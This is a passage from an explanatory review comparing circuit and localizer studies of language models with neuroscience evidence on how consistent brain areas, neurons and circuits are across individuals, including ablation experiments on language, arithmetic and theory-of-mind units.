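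On IOI, pairs of models from the same family had average scores of 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for Pythia, but pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a somewhat different one throughout Pythia. The exceptions were the 160- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models, which were more similar to one of the GPT-2 models than the other Pythia models were.

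However, grouping the models by algorithm also groups them by family, so the test can't separate the two explanations. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and recipe, which alone could make their activations harder to translate into each other. Retraining one model from several random seeds would be a cleaner test, because the data and design would stay the same.

### Common operations and complex tasks

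The evidence that roles recur is strongest for simple operations that are useful in almost any text. Heads that attend to the previous token, continue a repeated pattern or move on to the next item in a sequence appear in models of many sizes, often at similar points in training. Tigges and colleagues suggest this may be because models learn skills roughly in order of how often they are useful, so models trained on the same data would learn the most common ones early and in a similar order.

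This reasoning is weaker for rare or difficult skills. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. Addition with a remainder allows at least two solutions, and comparing two numbers may as well. The models in these studies are also small. The largest whose circuits Tigges and colleagues analysed has 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest in the number-comparison study has 9 billion.

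For complex behaviour, researchers often have no candidate algorithm to look for. Sun and Toneva made a first attempt by comparing how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it identifies parts of speech. The congruity score was 0.48 across all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, where grammar presumably matters most. Nobody knows the true algorithm, so the score can't be checked independently, and all the results come from GPT-2.

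## How stable brain anatomy is

Premise 3 is that a given brain area sits in roughly the same place in every healthy member of a species. The contrast with neural networks depends on this premise, because a name mover that changes heads from run to run is only remarkable if brain areas stay in place. Neuroscientists have measured how much brains vary at several scales, from whole areas down to single synapses, and the premise holds much better at some scales than at others.

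### A map of 180 areas

Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016), in *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, drew a widely used map from brain scans of 210 healthy young adults. Most earlier maps relied on a single property of the cortex. Glasser and colleagues combined four:

- Architecture: how thick the cortex is and how much myelin (the fatty insulation around axons) it contains.
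- Function: how it responds during seven tasks.
- Connectivity: which parts rise and fall in activity together while a person rests.
- Topography: orderly maps inside an area, such as the map of the visual field in visual cortex.

An algorithm searched the group average for lines where these properties change sharply, and two neuroanatomists decided which lines to accept as borders. In nearly all cases they required at least two independent measurements to change at the same place. They identified 180 areas in each hemisphere, 83 of them known from earlier work and 97 new.

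A group average can contain areas that few individuals have. Glasser and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise each area by its combination of properties, and ran it on 210 other people unrelated to the first group. It found 96.6 per cent of the areas, missing about 12 of the 360 in each person on average. It detected even the most often missed area in 73 per cent of people. A miss may mean that the person lacks the area or that the scans were too noisy to show it.

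The classifier did almost as well without task data (96.4 per cent). Researchers can therefore recognise an area by its tissue and connections without testing what it does. They have fewer features for identifying attention heads, which differ only in their learned weights and behaviour.

### Stretching without swapping

Brains differ in size and folding, so researchers have to align them before comparing areas. In many regions, an area's position relative to the folds varies from person to person. Glasser and colleagues therefore used the folds only for a rough first alignment, then aligned the brains further by myelin and resting activity. This removed much of the variation in position before the classifier was run, so the 96.6 per cent doesn't measure how much the positions of areas vary in unaligned brains.

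Researchers also align two neural networks before comparing them, but with fewer constraints, since they can match attention heads in any order within a layer. Aligning two cortices can only stretch and squeeze the cortical sheet, which can't swap two areas or cut one in half. This is enough to align most areas in most people, which is good evidence that the arrangement of areas recurs from person to person.

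Area 55b, a small frontal area that becomes active when people listen to stories, is an exception. It normally lies between two areas involved in eye movements, and in the left hemisphere 89 per cent of the first group had this arrangement. In nine people (4 per cent) 55b was shifted upwards, and in twelve (6 per cent) the two eye-movement areas met in the middle and split it in two. Stretching can't turn either arrangement into the usual one. The unusual layouts reappeared in the people who came back for a second scan, so scanner noise doesn't explain them. The classifier still identified 55b in the examples of both unusual layouts that Glasser and colleagues examined.

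Size also varies, even for areas with very clear borders. Van Essen and Glasser (2018) report in *Parcellating Cerebral Cortex* that the surface area of the primary visual cortex, whose border is very sharp under a microscope, differs up to twofold between individual macaques.

Some of the apparent variation between people is measurement error. Glasser and colleagues compared maps using the Dice score, which is twice the area that two patches share divided by the sum of their areas. The median score for two maps of the same person from separate scans was 0.72, which means that patches of equal size would share 72 per cent of their area. The group maps from the two sets of 210 people scored 0.96, because averaging removes most of the noise.

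### Why researchers locate language person by person

Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT locates the language network separately in each participant. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) uses the laboratory's scans of 806 adults to measure how much the network's position varies between people. Most participants read sentences and strings of non-words, and the researchers compared brain activity in the two conditions to locate the network. For each person, they marked the 10 per cent of voxels (small cubes of scanned tissue) that showed the clearest increase in activity for language. They then aligned the maps to a standard brain and calculated the proportion of people with a marked voxel at each point.

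This proportion would reach 1 if everyone's language network lay in exactly the same place, and would be about 0.1 everywhere if the marked voxels were scattered at random. The highest value was 0.82, in the left hemisphere. Aligning the folded surfaces of the brains instead of their volumes raised it to 0.90, so imperfect alignment accounts for part of the mismatch.

These values are high, but even at the point of greatest overlap on the volume map, almost one person in five lacks a marked voxel. Elsewhere the overlap is lower, and group averages become hard to interpret. Suppose a point responds to language with a strength of 1 in the 40 per cent of people whose language network includes it, and 0 in everyone else. The average response is 0.4, which looks like a weak language area even though nobody in the sample has a weak response there.

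Lipkin and colleagues found this kind of dilution in their data. Responses to language were smaller in regions defined from group data than in regions located in each person, and using Glasser's areas underestimated them badly, especially in the frontal lobe. The problem is worst where networks with different functions lie side by side. Broca's area, for instance, contains tissue that responds selectively to language next to tissue that responds to many kinds of difficult task, so an error of a centimetre can lead a researcher to measure the wrong network.

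The amount of active tissue also varied. In the left hemisphere, between about 1,200 and 2,600 voxels passed a fixed statistical threshold in the middle half of participants, and the full range was 0 to 4,887. These counts also depend on how strong a signal the scanner picks up from each person, so they are an imperfect measure of anatomical size.

Within one person the pattern was fairly steady, with a typical correlation of about 0.75 between left-hemisphere responses in odd and even runs of the experiment. That figure is slightly inflated because Lipkin and colleagues used the same measure to exclude poor sessions and to choose the best session for people with several. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities*, which maps functional networks in more than 9,900 people, similarly reports that the networks' general location is alike across individuals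 but their detailed layout is highly variable.

So a neuroscientist who wants the exact language tissue of a new participant does much the same as someone looking for name movers in a new model, and runs a test. The difference is that the neuroscientist knows roughly where to look. (Researchers have since run language localizers on language models as well.)

### Whether areas are the right units

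An area can recur in the same place without being the unit that performs a function, and some current evidence suggests that many areas are not such units. *The Extended Language Network* searched the parcels of three standard atlases for language-selective regions and found them in 20 of 72 parcels in one atlas, 42 of 96 in another, and 95 of 380 in the one based on Glasser's map. The search used only the most responsive tenth of each parcel, so a parcel could count even if most of it doesn't handle language. Still, one function crosses many anatomical borders, and the number of areas "for language" depends on the atlas.

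A named area may also lack a uniform function. *A cortical gradient in area 55b links language and somato-cognitive action networks* reports brain scans of 30 people as they heard, read, spoke and wrote words. It places 55b where the language network meets a network that connects body movement with planning, and proposes a continuous transition between them. The researchers divided 55b in half only to compare its two ends. If this account is right, 55b is a border zone between two functional units.

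Anatomists don't agree on a list of areas either. Van Essen and Glasser describe maps of the macaque cortex that have from 91 to 161 areas and often place the borders of same-named areas differently. For humans, the classical maps range from Brodmann's 47 areas to about 200. Researchers are still working to reconcile the maps. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, for example, compares Glasser's map with one based on myelin in post-mortem tissue.

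Van Essen and Glasser defend the idea of brain areas with a fairly modest definition of an area, as a region that differs reliably from its neighbours in function, architecture, connectivity or topography. They consider the area a fundamental unit of organisation but only one of many levels, and they don't require it to be uniform inside. The primary visual cortex of a macaque, for example, contains about 1,000 repeating modules per hemisphere, each about a millimetre across. They leave open whether the patches in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or colours are separate areas or parts of a larger one.

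They also object that the edge of a region that a localizer picks out is often just where a noisy signal crosses a statistical threshold. Such edges are much less reproducible than the lines along which activity changes fastest. Lipkin and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by taking the top 10 per cent of voxels, but that percentage is also a choice.

Neither side of this dispute denies that areas recur in a similar arrangement, which is all that premise 3 requires. The criticism is a stronger objection to an assumption people often adopt with the vocabulary, that identifying an area tells us what it does.

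### One rhythm from many settings

Researchers have studied variation in cells and synapses most thoroughly in the stomatogastric ganglion, a very small circuit of neurons that controls stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. Some of its neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the circuit's properties must be set to produce this rhythm.

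They built a model with three neurons: a pacemaker, which stands for several cells that fire together, and two followers called LP and PY. Seven synapses connect them. The pacemaker and LP came in five versions each and PY in six. Four of the synapses could take five strengths, from absent to extremely strong, and the three synapses onto PY could take six. The number of possible circuits is therefore

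$$(5 \cdot 5 \cdot 6) \times (5^4 \cdot 6^3) = 20{,}250{,}000.$$

Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as how long each burst lasts, and accepted a model if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. 452,516 models passed, or 2.2 per cent. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce the rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was almost never stronger than 3 nanosiemens on a scale that went up to 100.

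This freedom remains under stricter criteria. Prinz and colleagues also picked out groups of a few hundred models with almost the same rhythm, where all 15 features were within 10 per cent of a chosen example's values. Most synapses in these groups still covered the full range. A later study with a different kind of model, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found that seven of 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their permitted range in circuits that all fired in the same order.

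Biologists use the term degeneracy for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, argue that it occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations. The standard example is the genetic code, in which several different triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. Conversely, one structure can play several roles, which *Multistability and metastability* calls multifunctionality.

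A setting that works in a simulation may not be used by any lobster. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models is suitable for finding out how animals build their circuits. Measurements have since provided some evidence about real animals. In a keynote at the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (2018), Eve Marder reported that many important parameters of the real circuit vary two- to sixfold. That is far less than the model permits, but still a lot for circuits that do the same job.

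The crabs in Marder's experiments all coped well with large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity. At the extremes, the rhythms of these circuits broke down, exposing differences between animals that normal behaviour had hidden. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls these differences "cryptic" and notes that disturbing a circuit can reveal them.

The variation in the lobster results is different from the variation in premise 2. Every lobster has one LP neuron, which researchers can identify by its connections. The strength of its synapses can differ between lobsters, and the number of PY neurons ranges from five to eight, but LP's role doesn't move to another cell. The closest equivalent among transformers would be a set of models that all have their name mover at 9.6, with different weights inside it, but heads in retrained networks vary more than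 that.

### Cells that recur from fly to fly

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that anatomy can be stable at a fine scale. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) labelled the 139,255 neurons in a complete wiring diagram of one fly's brain. They compared it with the "hemibrain", an earlier, partial diagram from another fly. Nearly all the hemibrain neurons had a counterpart of the same shape in the new brain, and most cell types were highly consistent between flies.

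Still, Schlegel and colleagues couldn't reliably find about a third of the cell types that researchers had proposed for the hemibrain. The neurons were there, but the classification was based on one individual and included distinctions that the next individual didn't share.

They responded with a stricter definition, in which a cell type is a group of cells that resemble cells in a different brain more than any other cell in their own. Suppose a researcher has divided some similar neurons into groups A and B. If the closest match for each is a group in the other fly, A and B are separate types. If they resemble each other more than anything in the other fly, they should count as one type.

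One could hold attention heads to the same standard, but the stability score of Bali and colleagues doesn't measure whether a head resembles its own neighbours more than its best match in the other model.

Schlegel and colleagues found that the flies occasionally differed in the number of neurons of a given type and in those neurons' connections. In the mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory, total excitatory input differed but the ratio of excitation to inhibition stayed the same, which suggests that the circuit compensates.

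Results from flies don't carry over to the mammalian cortex. Cell types recur there too, but a type can have a huge number of members, and no one can identify the same individual neuron in two mice. So not all nervous systems become less consistent at finer scales. A fly's development specifies many individual cells, while a mammal's depends much more on chance and experience.

### Brains that change while behaviour stays the same

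A cortical neuron's function can also change within one animal. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes the study that brought this to wide attention, in which Driscoll and colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost without error. Over days and weeks, neurons gradually changed which part of the maze they responded to. A decoder (a program that reads information from neural activity) fitted to one day's recordings did worse and worse on later days. Researchers have also found this gradual change, called representational drift, in the hippocampus and in olfactory and visual cortex.

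Part of the change may come from the animals' behaviour, since a mouse that looks at things differently will have different activity in its visual system. *Changes in perceptual sampling* concludes that such changes in behaviour contribute to drift. But *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* recorded how mice moved and how hard they pushed against their apparatus, and found that neural activity changed at a similar rate all along the maze. If behaviour had caused the drift, neural activity should have changed fastest where behaviour changed most. The two findings are compatible if behaviour causes only some of the drift.

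If a cell's meaning changes, the areas that receive its signals must adjust. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, show that this is easier if drift happens in jumps. For example, if five of 100 cells that signal a mouse's position suddenly change while the other 95 stay consistent, a downstream area can treat the five as outliers and relearn them. If all 100 shift slightly every day, there is no stable majority to compare them with. In recordings from parietal and visual cortex, drift didn't follow the pattern expected from many small, random steps.

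In some theories, drift resembles the symmetries of neural networks. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* summarises one such theory, by Qin and colleagues, in which many arrangements of activity serve a task equally well and noisy learning moves the brain from one to another. The population's activity rotates as a whole but keeps its structure. A rotation of the residual stream relates two transformers in the same way, although in drift the two versions are the same brain at different times.

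Tigges and colleagues found that roles also move between heads during training, but the weights of a released model normally stay fixed. Head 9.6 of GPT-2 small will remain a name mover, while a neuron in a mouse's parietal cortex may have a different preference a month later. A map of the small components in a single network therefore stays accurate longer than a similar map of a single brain.

Injury and missing input can change the function of much larger pieces of cortex. Children who have a large left-hemisphere stroke around the time of birth often develop good language, with the right hemisphere handling much of the language processing. Similar damage in adults tends to cause lasting language problems. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to Braille and to speech, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses can cause mistakes in reading Braille.

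Even then, the location of a function isn't arbitrary. After an early stroke, language tends to occupy right-hemisphere regions that mirror the usual left-hemisphere ones. These regions often respond to language in healthy adults too. In the atlas by Lipkin and colleagues, overlap on the right reached 0.64. The visual cortex of a blind person stays at the back of the brain and keeps many of its usual connections. Neuroscientists disagree about whether it acquires a new function or makes more use of weak inputs that sighted people also have. These cases don't refute Premise 3, which concerns healthy brains, but they do rule out the stronger claim that an area's position determines what it does.

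### Matching scale with scale

Premise 3 is true of areas, with some variation in size and borders and a few unusual arrangements. It isn't true of single cells in the mammalian cortex. The argument in its original form compares the brain's areas with a network's heads and neurons, so part of the contrast comes from comparing a coarse scale with a fine one. A fairer comparison looks like this:

| Scale | Mammalian cortex, between individuals | Transformers, between random seeds |
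|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Areas keep nearly the same arrangement | Layers at the same depth contain similar kinds of neuron |
| Fine | Individual cells have no fixed counterparts | Head numbers are arbitrary, and few neurons have a close match |

He and colleagues found that the decisive heads in five retrained GPT-2 small models were numbered differently but at similar depths. A map of one model would therefore show roughly how deep to look in another, much as Lipkin's atlas narrows the search for language areas in a new participant's brain.

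Layers correspond only roughly to brain areas, though. A transformer's design sets the order of its layers, which accounts for some of their consistency, and a single layer can contain heads with unrelated roles. Heads don't correspond well to cells either. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, Glasser's map has 360 areas, and the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so heads are much closer in number to areas than to cells.

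For questions about placement, how the parts differ before learning begins matters more. Heads in the same layer start out interchangeable, while cortical areas already differ early in development, so in this respect heads are more like neighbouring neurons of the same type. For questions about damage, a head may be better compared to a cortical area, because switching off one head can remove a much larger share of a network's computation than the death of one neuron removes from a brain's.

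## Localizer and ablation experiments on language models

Neuroscientists find each person's language network with a localizer, a test that compares responses to two conditions, such as sentences and lists of non-words. Researchers can run almost the same test on a language model. The test identifies units by what they respond to, so it doesn't require a map, and it could be used to define parcels by function.

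### From the scanner to the model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and their co-workers took their stimuli directly from brain imaging. The procedure in AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, has five steps:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words.
2. Record the activation of every unit at the end of each string.
3. For each unit, compute how reliably its activation is higher for sentences than for non-words.
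4. Keep the units with the highest scores, at most 1 per cent of the total.
5. Set these units to zero, test the model's language skills, and repeat the test with the same number of random units removed instead.

A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, or 131,072 units, and 1 per cent of them is about 1,311.

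The score in step 3 is Welch's $t$, the difference between the two average activations divided by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_S - \bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of strings, for sentences ($S$) and non-words ($N$). Suppose one unit averages 2.0 for sentences and 1.5 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its $t$ is about 11. Another unit averages 40 and 35 with a standard deviation of 20. The difference is ten times as large, but $t$ is only 2.7 because the unit is so variable.

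Step 4 always yields a set of units, even in a model with no language network. If no unit had any real preference, the top 1 per cent of units would still have $t$-values above about 2.3 by chance. The evidence for a language network therefore has to come from the ablation or from new stimuli.

The choice of unit also matters, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. In a rotated copy of the model with the same outputs, the top 1 per cent would be different units, and removing them could have a different effect.

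### What happens without the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues localized language units in 18 models and ablated them in ten models of up to 13 billion parameters. Removing as little as 0.125 per cent of units, or about 164 in the Llama model, clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The effect size was 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for removing random units.

With 1 per cent removed, models could no longer finish "The quick brown fox". One version of Mistral 7B mostly repeated the word "fool". After random ablations, four of the five models in this demonstration still finished the sentence correctly, and the fifth wrote "lamb" instead of "dog".

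AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the units on material they had not used in the selection: sentences, scrambled words, grammatical sentences built from invented words, and scrambled invented words. The response pattern resembled that of the human language network, which responds most to sentences and least to scrambled invented words. The units also responded less to arithmetic, computer code and random characters than to natural language. These results make it unlikely that the selection was just noise.

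### Damage to language or damage in general

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers another explanation for the collapse. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even storing these values with less precision can ruin a model's performance. If the language units included a few of these outliers, removing them could do the same, whether or not they had anything to do with language. Zero is also an unusual value for most units, so setting them to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

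Their account of how outliers would enter the set is less convincing. They argue that methods based on activation differences tend to select units with large activations, but Welch's $t$ corrects for size. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 would not change its $t$. To enter the set, an outlier would still have to distinguish sentences from non-words reliably.

Some outliers may do that, though, and the random control wouldn't detect them, because a random 1 per cent of units has only a 1 in 100 chance of including any given one. A better control would remove units that are typically just as active but don't prefer sentences.

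Even this control would show only that the language units matter more than others, not that they matter specifically for language. Neuropsychologists test for such specificity with a double dissociation, which requires two lesions and two tasks. Suppose removing set A lowers a model's grammar score from 90 to 60 per cent and its arithmetic score from 90 to 88. Set A may be specialised for grammar, or grammar may just be easier to disrupt. If removing set B lowers arithmetic to 55 and grammar only to 87, grammar can't just be easier to disrupt. Outliers whose removal damages every task couldn't produce this pattern either.

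People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't show this separation. A model without its language units can't understand the question, so it fails every task posed in words. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models need these units, but weak evidence that the units are specialised for language.

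### Social reasoning and arithmetic

Neuroscientists have localizers for other brain networks. The multiple-demand network responds more to hard versions of many kinds of task than to easy ones. The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about what someone else believes or wants. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted both localizers, contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic for the multiple-demand network. For the theory-of-mind network, they contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign.

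Only three of ten models had multiple-demand units whose removal hurt performance on a mathematics benchmark as expected, with larger losses on harder questions. Four of ten had theory-of-mind units whose removal hurt performance on questions about beliefs more than random ablation did.

Ten stories per condition may be too few. If a unit's average responses in the two conditions differ by half a standard deviation, its expected $t$ is about 5.5 with 240 stimuli per condition, which stands out clearly. With ten, it is about 1.1, while the top 1 per cent of units with no preference would score above 2.6. Ten stories are enough for a brain scan partly because neighbouring voxels behave alike and researchers know roughly where to look, but neither is true of a model's units.

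In August 2025, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated these tests in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and five models that also process images, the largest with 90 billion parameters. They removed the 1 per cent of units that the localizer ranked highest, the 1 per cent with the lowest activation, or a random 1 per cent, drawn 15 times per model. They then tested the models on three social and three mathematical benchmarks.

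Removing the top units didn't lower scores significantly more than the control ablations did. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the least activated units lowered scores significantly more than removing the top ones. The deficits also weren't specific to the domain each localizer targeted. On all three social benchmarks, removing the units from the arithmetic localizer lowered scores more than removing those from the theory-of-mind localizer.

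A unit with low activation can still affect the model. Values in the residual stream can be negative, and setting a large negative value to zero changes the stream as much as removing an equally large positive one. This could explain why ablating the supposedly inactive units had an effect. But it doesn't show that the localizer worked, because ablating the units it ranked highest should still have had a larger effect than ablating random ones.

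Jamaa and colleagues also scored the answers that models wrote out, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues checked which of the given answers the model assigned the highest probability. A damaged model may fail to write an answer in the right format even if it still assigns the correct one the highest probability. General damage could therefore have hidden a more specific effect.

### A larger theory-of-mind localizer

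Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, addressed the shortage of stimuli by using GPT-5 to write 100 new examples for each condition, 1,400 in total, based on four kinds of material from brain imaging. They asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which means working out what a speaker implies, for example through irony. Some brain studies suggest that people use the same brain regions for both.

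Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Tsvilodub and colleagues then localized theory-of-mind units in 20 models and set them to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units with the weakest response to the contrast, in either direction. This avoids the problem with strongly negative units, but it doesn't match the two sets for activation size.

To check that the units' preferences were real, the researchers selected units using 90 per cent of the stimuli and tested them on the remaining 10 per cent, in each of ten rounds. With simple localizers, which pool all the conditions on each side of the contrast, the difference was significant in at least eight rounds. With stricter localizers, which require a unit to show the difference in every pair of conditions, it was significant in five to seven.

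Removing the units lowered accuracy on both kinds of task, but most of this damage wasn't specific to them:

| Effect of removing the theory-of-mind units | Theory of mind | Pragmatics |
|---|---|---|
| Drop compared with the intact model | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Extra drop compared with the control ablation | 0.06 | 0.07 |

These are coefficients from a statistical model. If they are on its usual logit scale, a drop of 0.25 lowers accuracy from 70 per cent to about 64.5, and ablating the theory-of-mind units reduces it by only about 1.4 points more than the control does. The control produces roughly three quarters of the same drop.

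Only the localizers based on false beliefs and on economic games identified units whose removal hurt performance credibly more than the control did. The localizer based on moral responsibility passed at least nine of the ten checks on new stimuli, but removing its units didn't have this effect. A unit can therefore respond reliably to a contrast without being important for the task.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible drop on two general language benchmarks after the ablations. This is weak evidence that language was spared, since the estimated drop was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35. They also couldn't show that pragmatics suffered more than general language. In a follow-up on selected models, the same ablations harmed entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box, about as much as the social tasks. The shared units may track entities, which false-belief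 stories require, rather than reason about minds.

### Comparing circuits instead of responses

Researchers using the localizer select units by how they respond, then test whether those units matter. Hanna and colleagues selected parts by their effect on the output from the start. They asked whether models separate formal competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues had drawn this distinction in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023).

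Hanna and colleagues found circuits for five formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, and five functional ones, including IOI and naming a country's capital, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Like Tigges and colleagues, they looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserves most of the model's performance, in this case at least 85 per cent. They call the preserved share faithfulness:

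$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}.$$

Here $m$ is the full model's score, $m_\emptyset$ its score on the corrupted sentence, and $m_C$ the circuit's score. Suppose the model's probability for "are" is higher than for "is" by 0.8 after "The keys on the cabinet" and lower by 0.8 after "The key on the cabinet". A circuit with a score of 0.56 then has a faithfulness of (0.56 + 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.85.

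They compared circuits by intersection over union, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 score 20/180, or 0.11.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness of one task's circuit on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
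| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlaps don't support a single formal-language network, because formal tasks share only slightly more connections with each other than with functional tasks. The human language network, by contrast, responds to both grammar and word meaning. Much of the overlap consists of connections between MLP blocks, which belong to every circuit, but excluding them lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

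The faithfulness scores do separate formal tasks from functional ones. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from single coordinates of their outputs. But one formal task's circuit typically recovers only 11 per cent of the performance on another. The formal tasks cluster together mainly because circuits for functional tasks perform them even worse.

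### Four domains in larger models

The clearest evidence for specialised networks comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026). The experiments used six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and 46 tasks in four domains: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain.

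Every problem came with an alternative version that has a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each MLP neuron, Han and colleagues estimated how much it contributes to the difference:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\nabla_i\mathcal{L},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\nabla_i\mathcal{L}$ is how strongly the model's preference between the two answers depends on it. A neuron that goes from 3 to 1 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.4. One that goes from 10 to 2 with a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.08, although its activation changes more. A neuron with a large response but little influence on the answer therefore ranks low, which isn't true of the localizer.

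For each task they kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. The overlap between two tasks, meaning the neurons in both sets as a share of those in either, averaged 12.9 per cent within a domain and 3.0 per cent between domains. At those rates, two sets of 1,000 neurons would share about 229 and 58 neurons respectively. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

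They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values from the alternative version, while the model worked on a different task:

| Neurons replaced | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Below 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

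This is a double dissociation, at least on average, because ablating each domain's neurons hurts that domain more than the others. Neither some tasks being easier to disrupt nor some neurons being needed for every task can explain this pattern. The figures for the other domains are averages across three domains, so a particular pair of domains could be less separate.

The overall averages, 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 between them, overstate the effect in a typical domain. Formal reasoning has 20 tasks, so it accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Some of these pairs consist of nearly identical tasks, such as addition in digits and addition in words. If we weight the four domains equally, the within-domain loss is about 19 points.

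The language result seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models couldn't do anything without their language units. Part of the difference may come from the replacement values. Neurons that process English grammar often have similar values on both versions of a physics question, so swapping those values does little even if the model depends on the neurons. However, Han and colleagues report similar results when they set neurons to zero or to their average.

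The type and number of units probably matter more. Zeroing a coordinate of the residual stream erases what every earlier layer wrote to it, while zeroing an MLP neuron removes a single contribution. Han and colleagues also removed a much smaller share of units, one tenth of what AlKhamissi and colleagues removed in their largest ablations. Han and colleagues' language tasks test narrow points such as agreement, so they identify neurons for those points rather than for everything a model needs to read a sentence. With these neurons disabled, models made grammatical errors but could still largely reason.

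The findings are closer to those of Hanna and colleagues than the titles suggest. In both studies, two tasks in the same group share only a minority of their parts. The results differ on how much is shared across groups, but one study compares connections and the other compares MLP neurons, and they also use different tasks and model sizes.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the grouping could reflect topics instead of kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which can represent the meaning of many words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the rest, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. But GPT-2 is also much worse at representing meaning than the large models, so this control alone isn't decisive. Other controls showed that the overlap carries information beyond prompt similarity.

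The evidence for separation within the models is stronger than the evidence that it matches the brain's. Han and colleagues note that many of these tasks haven't been tested in a brain scanner, so the brain networks they would engage are partly hypothetical. They argue that using separate neurons keeps different computations from interfering with each other, and that saving energy can't explain this separation in models because the training loss doesn't penalise active neurons. They suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they aren't fully independent of the human case.

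### The standards applied

A convincing claim about specialised units needs a double dissociation and a control matched for activation size. The result should also hold for stimuli that were not used to select the units, and in copies of the model trained from other seeds.

| Study | Double dissociation | Control for the ablation | New stimuli | Other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, language | No | Random units | Yes | No |
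| Jamaa and colleagues | No | Random and least activated units | Tested, but no specific effect | No |
| Hanna and colleagues | Partial, in what circuits can do | Natural values from corrupted sentences | Other tasks | No |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Not tested | Least selective units | Yes, for most localizers | No |
| Han and colleagues | Yes, on average | Neurons from other domains | Other tasks | No |

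None of these controls matches units for activation size. Han and colleagues have the least need for such a control, because their double dissociation rules out most of what it would detect. AlKhamissi and colleagues mention three seeds, but they used these to choose which random units to remove, not for training.

### A set in every model, or the same place in every model

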